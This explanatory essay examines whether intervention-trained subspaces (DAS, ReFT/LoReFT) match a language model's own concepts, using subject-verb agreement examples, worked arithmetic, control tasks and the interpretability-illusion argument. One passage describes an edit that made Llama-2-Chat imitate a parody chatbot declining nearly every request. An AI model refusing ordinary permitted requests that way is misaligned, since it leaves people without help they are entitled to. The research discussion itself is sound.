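# Whether subspaces learned by intervention training correspond to the model's own concepts

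## What does it mean for a learned subspace to match one of the model's concepts?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Much of it concerns language models, which take a text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assign a probability to every token that could come next. To make this prediction, the network computes long lists of numbers that nobody gave a meaning in advance. Researchers try to find which of these numbers, or combinations of them, stand for things that people have words for, such as the grammatical number of a noun or the sentiment of a review.

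Some methods look for a concept in a network by training a small edit to its activations. The researcher picks the concept, trains the edit until the output changes as it should when the concept changes, and concludes that the network represents the concept in the edited part. Critics doubt this conclusion because the training itself may create the effect that the researcher reports as a finding.

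Subject-verb agreement is a simple case that can illustrate both the methods and the dispute. English speakers continue "The author near the senators" with "is" and "The authors near the senators" with "are". The verb depends on whether the subject is singular or plural, not on the nearer noun "senators". *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) includes this pair among the 29 grammatical tasks in its benchmark for interpretability methods.

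### Where the information could be

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, turns each token into a vector and then updates the vectors layer by layer. The vector at one layer and one token position is a hidden state. In Pythia-1b, a small openly released model, each hidden state has 2,048 coordinates and there are 16 layers. Each layer computes an update from the current state and adds it to that state, and this running sum is called the residual stream. Arora and colleagues conclude that if the subject's number affects the verb, that information must be present in the residual stream at some token position in every layer, because it has no other path through the network.

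Attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers do the adding. Attention heads move information between positions. The model predicts the verb at "senators", three tokens after "author", so some head has to carry the grammatical number of "author" to that position. An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It expands the state into a longer vector (8,192 coordinates in Pythia-1b), applies a fixed nonlinear function to each of these coordinates (the "neurons"), and multiplies the result by a matrix called the down-projection, which returns 2,048 numbers. A matrix that takes 8,192 numbers to 2,048 must send at least 6,144 independent directions to zero. These directions are causally disconnected, because changing the neurons' values along them does not affect the layer's output.

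In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) traced subject number through Pythia-1b. Their circuit has ten neurons at the subject, one attention head in a late layer and eight neurons at the position where the model predicts the verb. Replacing these parts' activity with their activity on the sentence with the opposite subject number moved the model's preference between "is" and "are" 83% as far as changing the sentence itself did. They do not claim that the circuit is complete, since another head and some neurons at the preposition also carry a number signal.

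A model may store number along a direction rather than in a single coordinate. If the vector r has length one, the value of the state h along r is r·h, a weighted sum of h's coordinates. A single direction spans a one-dimensional subspace, and several perpendicular directions span a larger one. The linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks store concepts in this way, has considerable experimental support, and the methods below assume it.

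### Swapping part of one run into another

Researchers test whether part of a network's state affects its output by changing that part and observing the output. In an interchange intervention, also called activation patching, they run the network on a base input ("The author near the senators") but replace part of its state with the value that part has on a source input ("The authors near the senators"). If the network's preferred verb changes from "is" to "are", the copied value caused the change.

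The crudest version, whole-state patching, copies the entire state at a site (a given layer and position) and involves no learning. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, use it as a reference for learned edits because it transfers only what the network itself computes at the site. But it doesn't isolate a single concept. The state at "authors" encodes that the noun is plural, but presumably also which noun it is, where it stands in the sentence and much else, and a whole-state patch moves all of this together.

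Copying single neurons is finer but assumes that concepts line up with neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) criticizes earlier work of this kind for having to try candidate groups of neurons one by one and for assuming that different concepts occupy different neurons. It introduces distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns which part of the model's representation to copy.

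### Distributed alignment search, step by step

DAS begins with a guess about the algorithm. For verb agreement, the guessed algorithm might set one intermediate variable, PLURAL, from the subject and use it to choose between "are" and "is". *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a paper on whether such explanations are unique, calls this strategy "what-then-where" because it specifies the algorithm first and then searches for its place in the network.

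The researcher then pairs base and source inputs and uses the algorithm, not the network, to compute the correct answer for each swap. If PLURAL takes its value from the source "The authors near the senators" while the rest of the input stays as in the base, the algorithm outputs "are", which becomes the training label. Arora and colleagues train on 400 such pairs per task and test on 100 others.

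Next comes the choice of a site and a number of dimensions r. DAS starts with a random matrix R that has r rows and as many columns as the state has coordinates, with rows of length one at right angles to each other (orthonormal rows). The rows are r axes of a rotated coordinate system, and R times a state gives the state's r coordinates on those axes. With b the base state and s the source state, the patched state is

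b + Rᵀ(Rs − Rb).

Rs − Rb is the difference between the source and base states inside the subspace, and Rᵀ maps it back to ordinary coordinates. The patched state therefore matches the source inside the subspace and the base outside it.

Training adjusts R and leaves the network's weights frozen. For each pair, the network runs on the base with the patch in place. The loss falls as the output gives more probability to the algorithm's answer, and gradient descent rotates the axes to reduce the loss. Researchers usually choose the size r by trial and error, but Boundless DAS, introduced in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns r along with the rotation.

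Geiger and colleagues give an example small enough to compute by hand. Their network has two inputs, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and should output "true" only if both are. Its two neurons hold

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

which is the input rotated by 20 degrees, and the answer is "true" when h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 exceeds zero. The hypothesised algorithm stores the first input in a variable V₁, which plays the part that PLURAL plays in the grammar example.

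The base input (false, true) has state b = (−0.34, 0.94) and a final sum of −1.2, so the network outputs "false". The source input (true, true) has state s = (0.60, 1.28). If V₁ comes from the source, both of the algorithm's variables are true, so the algorithm outputs "true". Copying only the first neuron from the source gives the state (0.60, 0.94) and a sum of −0.26, so the network wrongly outputs "false". If R is instead the single row (0.94, 0.34), then Rb = 0 and Rs = 1, so the patch adds (0.94, 0.34) to b. The patched state is (0.60, 1.28) and the sum is 0.08, so the network outputs "true", as the algorithm does.

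In that pair the inputs differ only in V₁, so the patch reproduces the whole source state. With the source (true, false), whose state is (0.94, 0.34), patching one direction and patching the whole state give different answers. Rs is again 1, so patching the direction again gives the state (0.60, 1.28) and the answer "true". Patching the whole state would also bring over the false second input, giving a sum of −0.52 and the answer "false". Copying one direction therefore transfers V₁ without changing the other variable. In a two-neuron network this direction can be read off the weights, but in a language model DAS has to search for it.

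The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network outputs what the hypothesised algorithm predicts. If the intervention correctly changes "is" to "are" on 95 of 100 pairs, IIA is 95%. At 100%, the network's output matches the algorithm's for every intervention in the set. IIA ignores the size of the effect, so an intervention that makes "are" only slightly more likely than "is" scores the same as one that makes "are" overwhelmingly likely. Arora and colleagues instead measure how far the intervention shifts the log odds between the two verbs.

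DAS can fail. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports using Boundless DAS to search for the carry digit in four-digit addition problems in two checkpoints of a model with 4,096-dimensional states. The learned subspaces took up about half of the residual stream, and swapping them gave the exact counterfactual answer on 1.6% and 12.5% of held-out problems. Even on the problems used for tuning, the rates were 3.1% and 9.4%. DAS does much better on subject number. In the attention head that carries number in Pythia-1b, Yao and colleagues found that swapping one direction out of 256 shifted the verb preference about as much as swapping the whole head, while swapping the other 255 dimensions hardly changed it.

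### Other ways to get a direction

*ReFT* (2024) modifies the DAS patch so that it needs no source input. In LoReFT, the paper's main method, a second learned map computes the subspace's new value from the base state, and both maps are trained to produce correct answers on a task. The paper presents this family of methods, called representation fine-tuning, as an efficient substitute for ordinary fine-tuning, which trains a model's weights further on new data. LoReFT uses nearly the same formula as DAS, but the paper does not claim to have found a concept.

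Other methods find a direction without running the edited network. A probe is a classifier trained to predict a concept from hidden states, and the weights of a linear probe that separates "singular" from "plural" form a direction. A simpler method, the difference of means, subtracts the average state for singular subjects from the average state for plural subjects. Dictionary features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained without labels to rebuild hidden states from a few active directions at a time. The researcher then works out what each direction seems to respond to. Yao and colleagues describe work by Marks and colleagues that used such features to assemble circuits of fewer than 250 nodes for subject–verb agreement.

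Tanyel and Ayvaz argue that what a method's objective rewards matters more than the usual division into supervised and unsupervised methods, which groups probes with DAS because both need labels. A probe is trained to classify states correctly, and a sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct activations accurately with few active directions. The difference of means involves no optimisation beyond computing the averages. None of these methods uses what the network would output if someone patched the direction. DAS, in its common form, is trained on that output, and its objective keeps rewarding a larger effect after the answer has flipped. LoReFT is also trained on the output after the edit, but with a task's labels in place of an algorithm's predictions.

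### Three claims in one sentence

The claim that a subspace is the model's concept of number can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

The weakest claim is that the subspace carries information about the concept, so that anyone who knew the state's coordinates there could tell, for example, singular from plural. A probe that works on held-out sentences is good evidence for this, but it shows little about the network's computation. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) describes neurons whose activity correlates strongly with a concept but has little or no effect on predictions in tasks that involve it.

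A stronger claim is that the network *uses* this subspace for this concept when it processes ordinary inputs. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, tested whether BERT, a model that fills in blanked-out words, uses the information about subject number that it encodes. They trained a linear probe for subject number, removed the direction it found, and repeated this on what remained, for up to eight directions. They then moved BERT's states to the opposite side along those directions. Before the edit, BERT chose the correct verb form 91.7% of the time. After they edited all positions at layer 8, it chose the wrong form 84.6% of the time. When they edited only the subject's position, BERT still chose correctly 57.5% of the time, so the information had spread to other positions by that layer. The same edit on words without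 number did not measurably harm BERT's predictions, whereas an edit along eight random dimensions made its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts) about 53 times worse.

This is strong evidence that BERT uses the subspace, but the intervention may have created states that BERT seldom produces by itself. An exact reflection would have flipped the sign of each coordinate, whereas the headline figures come from an intervention that also multiplied each coordinate by four. Hao and Linzen report that the strength of the intervention changed the size of the effect but not its pattern. However, every subspace patch combines part of one run with the rest of another, and the result may be a state that no ordinary sentence produces. Makelov, Lange and Nanda object to DAS on these grounds, arguing that a patch can act through a pathway that is dormant on ordinary inputs.

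The strongest claim is about *uniqueness*: this subspace is the only one for the concept, or at least the natural one, and the concept is the right name for it. Geiger and colleagues met the naming problem in their own results. They fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence entails another when the two differ in a single word, as "taxi" and "car" do. DAS found a subspace at layer 9 that matched a variable for "the first word entails the second", with an IIA of 100%. They then trained a second rotation inside that subspace and found that it split almost perfectly into one part for the identity of each word, with an IIA of up to 98%. What had looked like an entailment relation was a pair of words stored side by side. In a different network, trained to compare pairs of objects, a subspace for "the left pair are equal" did not split in this way, and the corresponding score stayed near the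 chance level of 50%. (These are the best of three training runs, scored on the training data, so the exact values probably flatter the method. The contrast between the networks is too wide for that to explain.)

The naming problem also arises in the grammar example. For every sentence in the task's pairs, "the subject is plural" and "the next verb should be plural" are either both true or both false. A direction for either would pass the same test, so IIA on those pairs cannot show which one DAS has found.

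Some of the indeterminacy is mathematical. Replacing R by QR, for any r × r rotation Q, rotates the axes within the learned subspace but leaves the patch unchanged, because RᵀQᵀQR = RᵀR. So DAS can at most identify a subspace, and the individual axes inside it mean nothing without further evidence. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) shows that the ambiguity extends to whole algorithms. One circuit checks whether the left pair of inputs match, checks whether the right pair match, and compares the two results. Another computes the left match and the final answer directly from the inputs. The right match can always be recovered from the left match and the final answer, so relabelling the variables turns one circuit into the other. Geiger, Harding and Icard warn that loose rules about which relabellings are allowed may permit too many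 claims about what a system represents. The direction that represents a concept may also change with depth. Yao and colleagues used DAS to find a single number direction in the residual stream, but it appeared to change from layer to layer as the MLPs added more information about number.

### Discovery or fine-tuning

Proponents of DAS take a high IIA to show that the method has found structure already present in the network. They reason that because the weights are frozen, the patched network can only use mechanisms it already had, and the rotation only finds the coordinates that make those mechanisms readable. Wu and colleagues argue that the higher the IIA, the more confidently one can reason about the algorithm in place of the network, and that at 100% the algorithm faithfully explains the network's behaviour under the interventions performed. Other papers often use stronger wording.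 *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) takes high IIA to mean that the network faithfully implements the hypothesised algorithm.

On the rival reading, DAS is a form of fine-tuning. Gradient descent adjusts free parameters until the network gives the answers the researcher has chosen, and a large network may contain some direction that yields those answers even if it never used that direction for the concept. Arora and colleagues found DAS the most effective method on their benchmark, but they also confirmed an earlier finding that it can make a model produce arbitrary input–output mappings. ReFT uses nearly the same edit to teach models tasks.

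If DAS only discovers mappings the network already has, it should not be able to install one that the network never learned. But if it only trains new mappings, it is harder to see why it should fail on the carry digit when given half of the residual stream, or why a direction should work on sentences outside its training data. Both readings predict a high IIA on the training pairs, so that score cannot settle the matter unless it is compared with results for the whole state, arbitrary labels, networks that cannot do the task, and directions found without using the output.

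## Is a trained intervention anything more than fine-tuning in another form?

The charge of fine-tuning applies most directly to ReFT, which was introduced as a fine-tuning method. DAS uses almost the same formula as LoReFT. If the subspaces that LoReFT learns need not match any concept in the model, then any meaning in DAS's subspaces must come from what DAS does differently.

### The LoReFT formula

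LoReFT replaces a hidden state h, a vector of d numbers, with

h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh).

As in DAS, the r orthonormal rows of R span the edited subspace. W is a second r × d matrix with no constraints, and b is a list of r constants (in the DAS formula, b meant the base state). Rh gives the state's coordinates in the subspace, and the edit replaces them with exactly Wh + b, because RRᵀ is the identity. The edit doesn't change the part of the state orthogonal to the subspace. Gradient descent fits R, W and b to the task's answers while the model's weights stay frozen.

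The demand for orthonormal rows looks like a restriction on what LoReFT can learn, but it excludes nothing. Take any edit of the form h + U(Vh + c), where U is a d × r matrix, V is an r × d matrix and c is a list of r constants. The Gram–Schmidt procedure turns U's columns into perpendicular unit vectors, which gives U = RᵀT for some R with orthonormal rows and some r × r matrix T. Then

U(Vh + c) = Rᵀ(TVh + Tc).

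Setting W = TV + R and b = Tc makes Wh + b − Rh equal to TVh + Tc, so LoReFT performs the same edit. In two dimensions, for example, let U be the column (3, 4), V the row (1, 0) and c = 2. The edit sends the state (1, 0) to (1, 0) + 3·(3, 4) = (10, 12). The column (3, 4) has length 5, so T = 5, R = (0.6, 0.8), W = 5·(1, 0) + (0.6, 0.8) = (5.6, 0.8) and b = 10. LoReFT then adds 5.6 + 10 − 0.6 = 15 times (0.6, 0.8), which is (9, 12), giving the same state.

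This unconstrained edit is closely related to LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common fine-tuning method that trains relatively few parameters. LoRA keeps a weight matrix fixed and adds to it the product of two thin trained matrices. *ReFT* notes that its simplified variant DiReFT, which drops the orthonormality constraint and the −Rh term, amounts to LoRA applied directly to hidden states at chosen positions. By the derivation above, the same holds for LoReFT. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a technical report written with an AI model, proves that for a single hidden state, LoReFT is LoRA on an identity layer, which would otherwise pass the state through unchanged.

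The orthonormal basis is a way to represent the edit. Anyone could compute such a basis for an ordinary LoRA update after training, and few people would say that the training had therefore found a concept.

The ablations in *ReFT* are consistent with the algebra. On four sets of arithmetic word problems, LoReFT averaged 42.6% with the language model LLaMA-7B and 49.6% with LLaMA-13B. The same formula without the orthonormality constraint averaged 42.4% and 49.0%. The standard deviations over three runs were between 0.46 and 0.71 points, so these differences are too small to mean much. Removing Wh, which forces the edit to write the same constants for every input, lowered the averages more, to 37.1% and 47.4%.

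The rotations that leave a DAS patch unchanged leave a LoReFT edit unchanged too, provided that W and b rotate along with R. For any r × r rotation Q, replacing (R, W, b) by (QR, QW, Qb) turns the added term into

(QR)ᵀ(QWh + Qb − QRh) = RᵀQᵀQ(Wh + b − Rh) = Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh).

Single rows of R are therefore as arbitrary here as they are in DAS. Ordinary LoRA has an even larger ambiguity. *LoRA-Muon* (2026) shows that multiplying one of LoRA's two factors by any invertible r × r matrix and the other by its inverse changes neither their product nor the subspaces they span.

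An edit that uses all r directions of R determines their span, because no other r-dimensional subspace can produce the same edit. But whether a different edit with a different span would have solved the task equally well is an empirical question.

### Copying a value or choosing one

The two formulas are the same except that DAS uses Rs, the source state's coordinates, where LoReFT uses Wh + b. DAS therefore learns only where to write, and the value it writes must come from a real run of the network on another input. If the source equals the base, the patch does nothing. LoReFT also learns what to write, and its value may be one that the network never produces.

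The value that LoReFT writes may also come from an unrelated feature, because LoReFT reads through W and writes through R, whereas DAS reads and writes through the same directions. Suppose a researcher trained LoReFT to make a model use plural verbs after every singular animal noun, so that it continued "The dog near the senator" with "are". W could pick out a direction that distinguishes animals from other things, and R could write into the direction that the model uses for number. The edit would then connect two unrelated features, and accuracy on the task could still be high. DAS is less able to learn such a rule because it has to read and write with one set of directions, but it still could, since a single direction can mix two features.

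The table lists how many parameters each rank-one edit trains at one layer of a model with d = 4,096, such as LLaMA-7B. Requiring R to have length one removes one degree of freedom.

| Edit | What training chooses | Numbers stored | Free numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | a direction | 4,096 | 4,095 |
| LoReFT without Wh | a direction and one constant value | 4,097 | 4,096 |
| LoReFT | a direction and a rule for computing the value from the state | 8,193 | 8,192 |

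At rank r, *EasySteer* (2025) gives LoReFT's stored parameter count as 2rd + r. After allowing for the constraint and the rotations, Li and colleagues get r(2d + 1 − r) free dimensions, while a DAS subspace has r(d − r). The difference is r(d + 1), which is the number of entries in W and b, so all the extra dimensions determine what LoReFT writes into the subspace.

Yet the number of trained parameters alone explains little, as the failed search for the carry digit shows. Boundless DAS learned subspaces in that search so large that specifying one takes roughly four million numbers. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* also tried four layers and two positions, and compared three random seeds. Even with that much freedom, the edit failed when it had to copy its values from real runs.

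That is a reason to give a high DAS score more weight than a high ReFT score. But a high DAS score doesn't guarantee that the subspace corresponds to one of the model's own concepts. Arora and colleagues showed this by getting DAS to install arbitrary input–output mappings.

### What the ReFT developers claim

*ReFT* reports that LoReFT does well on several benchmarks against other fine-tuning methods that train few parameters. On eight sets of commonsense questions, LLaMA-7B averaged 80.2% with LoReFT and 74.7% with LoRA, although LoReFT trained parameters equal to 0.031% of the model's weights and LoRA trained 0.826%. When Llama-2 7B was trained on instruction-following data, GPT-4 preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model 85.6% of the time with LoReFT and 80.9% with full fine-tuning. LoRA was better at arithmetic, scoring 46.9% to LoReFT's 42.6% on LLaMA-7B.

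The paper also claims that ReFT is more interpretable than any existing method of parameter-efficient fine-tuning. It argues that interpreting neurons one at a time faces a serious challenge, because a small linear subspace spread over many neurons can steer a model across a vast number of tasks. It recommends starting instead from the assumption that neurons play different roles in different contexts.

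The result shows that a distributed edit can be powerful, but not that the edited subspace has a meaning of its own. LoRA controls many tasks too. Later work has sometimes blurred this distinction. *Representation Finetuning for Continual Learning* (2026) describes the edit as calibrating a representation within a low-rank subspace rather than optimising it in a black-box manner. But gradient descent chooses R, W and b, and restricting the edit to a few dimensions makes it small without making it transparent. The review *From Weights to Activations* (2026) more plainly treats such edits as a way of adapting models, and rates LoReFT on qualities like reliability, generalisation and reversibility.

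*ReFT* says that exactly how the method works deserves deeper exploration, and that its power may come from creating new causal pathways or from changing the strength of existing ones. It leaves the choice between these two explanations to future research. The Stanford NLP project page leans towards the second, suggesting that readers think of LoReFT as strengthening or weakening existing pathways.

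ReFT's developers distinguish it from other fine-tuning by where it acts in the text. LoRA changes a weight matrix and so affects every token, whereas ReFT edits only a few chosen positions in the prompt. This difference is real, and it is the main reason Li and colleagues know of no way to fold a LoReFT edit into a model's existing weights. But the choice of positions has no bearing on whether the edited directions stood for anything before training.

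### How much text fits into one direction

An appendix to *ReFT* tests the capacity of a single rank-one edit. The edit omits the Wh term, which leaves 4,097 trained parameters for LLaMA-7B and 5,121 for LLaMA-13B, and is applied at one layer to the last token of a short meaningless prompt. It was trained to make the model continue with the opening of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. For most choices of layer, both models reproduced 2,048 tokens without a mistake. Beyond that length the 7B model failed abruptly, while the 13B model did better up to 2,560 tokens.

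With a single prompt, training a rank-one edit can set the entire hidden state at the edited position to any value. The edited state is h + (b − r·h)r, where r is the trained direction. For any target state t, if r points from h to t and b = r·t, the edit lands exactly on t. The test therefore measures how much text a frozen LLaMA can generate from one well-chosen state, and the result could have been the same whatever the model's own directions mean.

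Familiar text also made the task much easier. Recovery was far worse when the experimenters scrambled the book's words, and the limit for random sequences was 128 tokens. The paper suggests that the book was probably in the models' pretraining data. It gives the capacity of a rank-one edit as over 128 bits, which looks low. If the random tokens were drawn uniformly from LLaMA's vocabulary of 32,000, each carried about 15 bits, for a total of about 1,900 bits.

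A second experiment bears more directly on concepts. The experimenters gave each of many prompts its own ID number and assigned each ID a random token as its answer. A single rank-one edit reliably stored up to 256 of these pairs, with near-perfect recall at layer 20 of the 13B model. Because the answers were random, no concept in the model could have linked the IDs to them.

*ReFT* takes this as evidence that token identities lie superimposed in the ordinary coordinates and that the learned projection can partly disentangle them, but the formula suggests a different explanation. According to the appendix, this test used the same simplified edit as the *Alice* test, which sets the coordinate along r to the same constant b for every prompt. After the edit, that coordinate holds no information about which ID the prompt contained. The information that distinguishes the 256 answers must come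 from the part of the state that the edit left unchanged or from the earlier tokens, which include the ID. Training seems to have found a value for one coordinate at which the later layers happen to map each ID to its assigned token. It would be wrong to conclude from the recall score alone that the direction encodes the answers.

### Arbitrary labels

Researchers who study probes call such an exercise a control task. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word type a random label and trained a probe to predict it. The labels follow no linguistic rule, so a probe can only get them right by memorising them. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Probes on the second layer of ELMo, an early language model, had about the same part-of-speech accuracy as probes on random representations,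 but much higher selectivity.

Researchers still use the method for probes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict from a hidden state whether a model will recover the right answer. To test whether the probes merely recognised the state's position in the text, one of its controls shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. This keeps each position's success rate but removes any other link between states and labels. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat their shuffled counterparts, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, where chance is 0.5.

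A similar control for LoReFT would train one edit on a task's real answers and another, of the same rank and at the same sites, on shuffled answers, then compare their accuracy. There appears to be no published selectivity score of this kind for ReFT. The closest result is the codebook of 256 pairs, which shows that LoReFT can memorise but not how much it does so on tasks such as commonsense questions. High accuracy on held-out questions rules out pure memorisation of the training answers, but the edit could still have learned a new rule that generalises.

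*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its three probing methods all did substantially worse on arbitrary labels when a randomised language model replaced the trained one. Success on a control task therefore depends on the network as well as on the trained add-on. The memorisation tests fit this, since an edit with the same few thousand parameters could make the model reproduce much more of *Alice* than of random text. A control score for LoReFT would measure the edit and the frozen model together, so it could not isolate the capacity of the edit.

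### Random directions and repeated runs

Experiments on weights suggest that good accuracy doesn't require the right subspace, since training can still work when restricted to directions chosen at random. Research on intrinsic dimension measures how few trainable numbers suffice when a fixed random map spreads them over all of a model's weights. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta reported in 2020 that training 200 such numbers brought the language model RoBERTa to 90% of full fine-tuning's performance on a paraphrase task.

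VeRA, a variant of LoRA, is a more recent example. It freezes both of LoRA's thin matrices at random values, shares them across layers and trains only two lists of scaling factors. *ReFT* compares it with LoRA and LoReFT on six language-understanding tasks. With RoBERTa-large, VeRA and LoRA both averaged 87.8 and LoReFT 88.0. With the smaller RoBERTa-base, VeRA averaged 85.2, LoRA 86.6 and LoReFT 83.6. *ReFT* notes that VeRA's code picks the best epoch on the same data used for the final score, so VeRA's figures may be somewhat high. VeRA's directions are also not purely random, since one of its trained lists rescales every output coordinate and so adapts them to the task.

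*ZO-Act* (2026) also fixes its directions in advance, but takes them from the model's activations. It reports that when Llama-3-8B was fully fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence entails another, the strongest activation direction at each of three depths hardly moved. That one direction already captured a clear part of the gradient, which determines how training changes the weights. The strongest direction in a layer's activations presumably reflects something much more general than entailment, but it was still useful for the task.

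All of this concerns changes to weights. The corresponding test for LoReFT would freeze R at random values and train only W and b, but no one seems to have published such a test. The outcome would probably depend on the task. In the *Alice* test, freezing R would leave a single trainable number, which could hardly store 2,048 tokens. With several ranks, many layers and a W that takes the whole state as input, a random R might do much better.

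The evidence from repeated training is just as indirect. *ReFT* averages its scores over two to five random seeds, and the scores agree closely, but it doesn't compare the subspaces, which would take little compute. If R₁ and R₂ come from two runs, the sum of the squared entries of R₁R₂ᵀ, divided by r, equals 1 when their rows span the same subspace and averages r/d for random subspaces, which is about 0.002 at rank 8 in LLaMA-7B. Rotating the rows of either matrix within their span doesn't change this value. *ZO-Act* uses the same measure to check the stability of its activation subspace. If two runs reached equal accuracy with low overlap, that would show that the task doesn't single out one subspace. High overlap would count against the idea that any convenient direction will do, though the runs might share a bias towards the same artificial solution.

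Some recent work on ordinary fine-tuning finds that training settles on a particular direction. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model by training on the teacher's seemingly unrelated outputs, such as number sequences. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that fine-tuning gradually installs a single direction in the student's residual stream, closely aligned with a vector for the teacher's trait. Students trained on neutral sequences showed alignments of only about 0.1. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) created the teacher's trait by adding a vector at chosen layers. The student's states shifted along that vector, and steering the teacher at different layers changed which of the student's layers shifted most.

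These results weaken the view that fine-tuning is a blind search that could end up anywhere. They also make it harder to distinguish learning a direction from fine-tuning, because here updating the weights produced a direction. An investigator who examined only the finished student would find a clean direction with a clear meaning that training had put there.

Testing outside the training range may be a better way than accuracy on familiar inputs to tell whether an intervention uses the model's own concepts or has only been fitted to the task. In *Beyond Owls*, Blank et al. (2026) optimised a single vector, added to one layer's output, for tasks that student models had learned subliminally. One task was to imitate a random neural network, an arbitrary function that no pretrained concept would match. The vector matched the student on inputs like those in training but did much worse on inputs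 between the training points. In a counting task, the vector reached 48.8% accuracy within the training range, against 44.1% for one fine-tuned student. On counts from 11 to 15, outside that range, the vector scored 0.0%, while another student kept 11.1%. A fixed vector is the simplest edit in the ReFT family, so a full LoReFT might generalise better. Still, a vector can score well on familiar inputs without having learned the rule behind them.

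### "Pretraining does all the hard work"

Defenders reply that a tiny edit can succeed only if the pretrained model already has the ability. Stanford NLP calls this a bet that pretraining supplies the abilities and that fine-tuning is like a style transfer that moves the model to the right part of its output space.

A good deal of evidence suggests that trained interventions draw on abilities the model already has. *ReFT* describes an intervention with 32,772 parameters, trained for half a minute on five examples, that made Llama-2-Chat imitate a parody chatbot that declines nearly every request. Five examples are too few to teach a model to write polite English evasions, so the model must already have been able to write them. Instruction-following also took few examples. An intervention trained on a thousand of them gave Llama-2 7B a win rate of 81.9%, about a point above full fine-tuning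 on the entire dataset, which was 64 times larger.

So the edit draws on what the model can already do, but the model may not keep that ability in the edited subspace, or use the subspace this way without the edit. Prefix-tuning, which trains a few artificial tokens at the start of the prompt, depends on the pretrained model just as much. It raised LLaMA-7B to 64.6% on the commonsense questions with about as many trained parameters as LoReFT. The artificial tokens are an input that gets a useful response, and no one takes them to be where LLaMA stores common sense.

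The premise that a small edit to a frozen model works by drawing on abilities the model already has also needs qualifying. The frozen model could already produce each of the 256 codebook tokens, but the pairing of IDs with tokens came from training. An edit that is small relative to seven billion weights may still be large relative to the task. LoReFT's commonsense runs trained about two million parameters to choose among a handful of options per question. Failure is no clearer a guide to what the model can do, since LoRA did better than LoReFT on arithmetic with LLaMA-7B. *ReFT* suggests that an edit to the prompt may lose its effect over a long chain of reasoning. An untrained network would be a harder test of the premise, because it has no abilities to draw on.

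Even where the premise holds completely, the loss depends only on the output, so it does not push gradient descent toward the pathways the model uses on ordinary text.

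## How can patching a subspace create a pathway the model does not normally use?

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, showed that DAS can succeed through a pathway that the model does not use on ordinary inputs. The patched subspace combines two directions, neither of which has any effect when patched alone. The researchers demonstrated this in a three-unit network and then found it in GPT-2.

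### Mixing two directions

For a single direction v of length one, the DAS formula reduces to

b + (v·s − v·b)v,

where b and s are again the base and source states. The patch can change the output only if two conditions hold. The values v·s and v·b must differ, since otherwise the patch adds nothing. And the later layers must respond when the state moves along v. A direction that the model uses for the concept meets both conditions, but a direction can also meet them by combining two unrelated ones.

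Let u be a causally disconnected direction whose value differs between the base state b and the source state s. Patching u has no effect, because nothing later in the network depends on it. Let w be a dormant direction, at right angles to u. The later layers would respond to a change along w, but its value is the same in both runs, so patching w changes nothing. Patching along v = (u + w)/√2 does change w. The difference v·s − v·b comes entirely from u, and the patch adds half of the difference along u to the base state's coordinates on both u and w. The later layers ignore the change along u but respond to the change along w.

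If the network discards the u component of what a DAS patch writes, the patch effectively reads from one direction, u, and writes to another, w. This makes DAS more like LoReFT, which uses separate matrices for reading and writing.

Makelov and colleagues also prove that an equal mixture of the two directions works best. If v = u cos α + w sin α, where w is the dormant direction, the patch moves the state along w by sin α cos α times the difference along u. That product is largest at 45 degrees, where it equals one half, so a patch of this kind can move the state along w by at most half the difference along u.

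### The three-unit network

Their toy network multiplies its input x by the write weights (1, 0, 1) to get three hidden units, then combines these using the read weights (0, 2, 1). The hidden state is (x, 0, x) and the output is 0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x, so the network copies its input. Unit 1 varies with x but is disconnected because its read weight is zero. Unit 2 has a read weight of 2 but is dormant because it is always zero. Unit 3 carries the signal from input to output.

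A base input of 1 gives the hidden state (1, 0, 1), and a source input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Their projections onto v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 are 1/√2 and 5/√2, so the patch adds 4/√2 times v, which is (2, 2, 0), to the base state. The table compares this patch with others.

| What the patch copies from the source | Patched hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
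| Unit 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Units 1 and 2 together | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| The direction (1, −1, 0)/√2 | (3, −2, 1) | −3 |
| The whole state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

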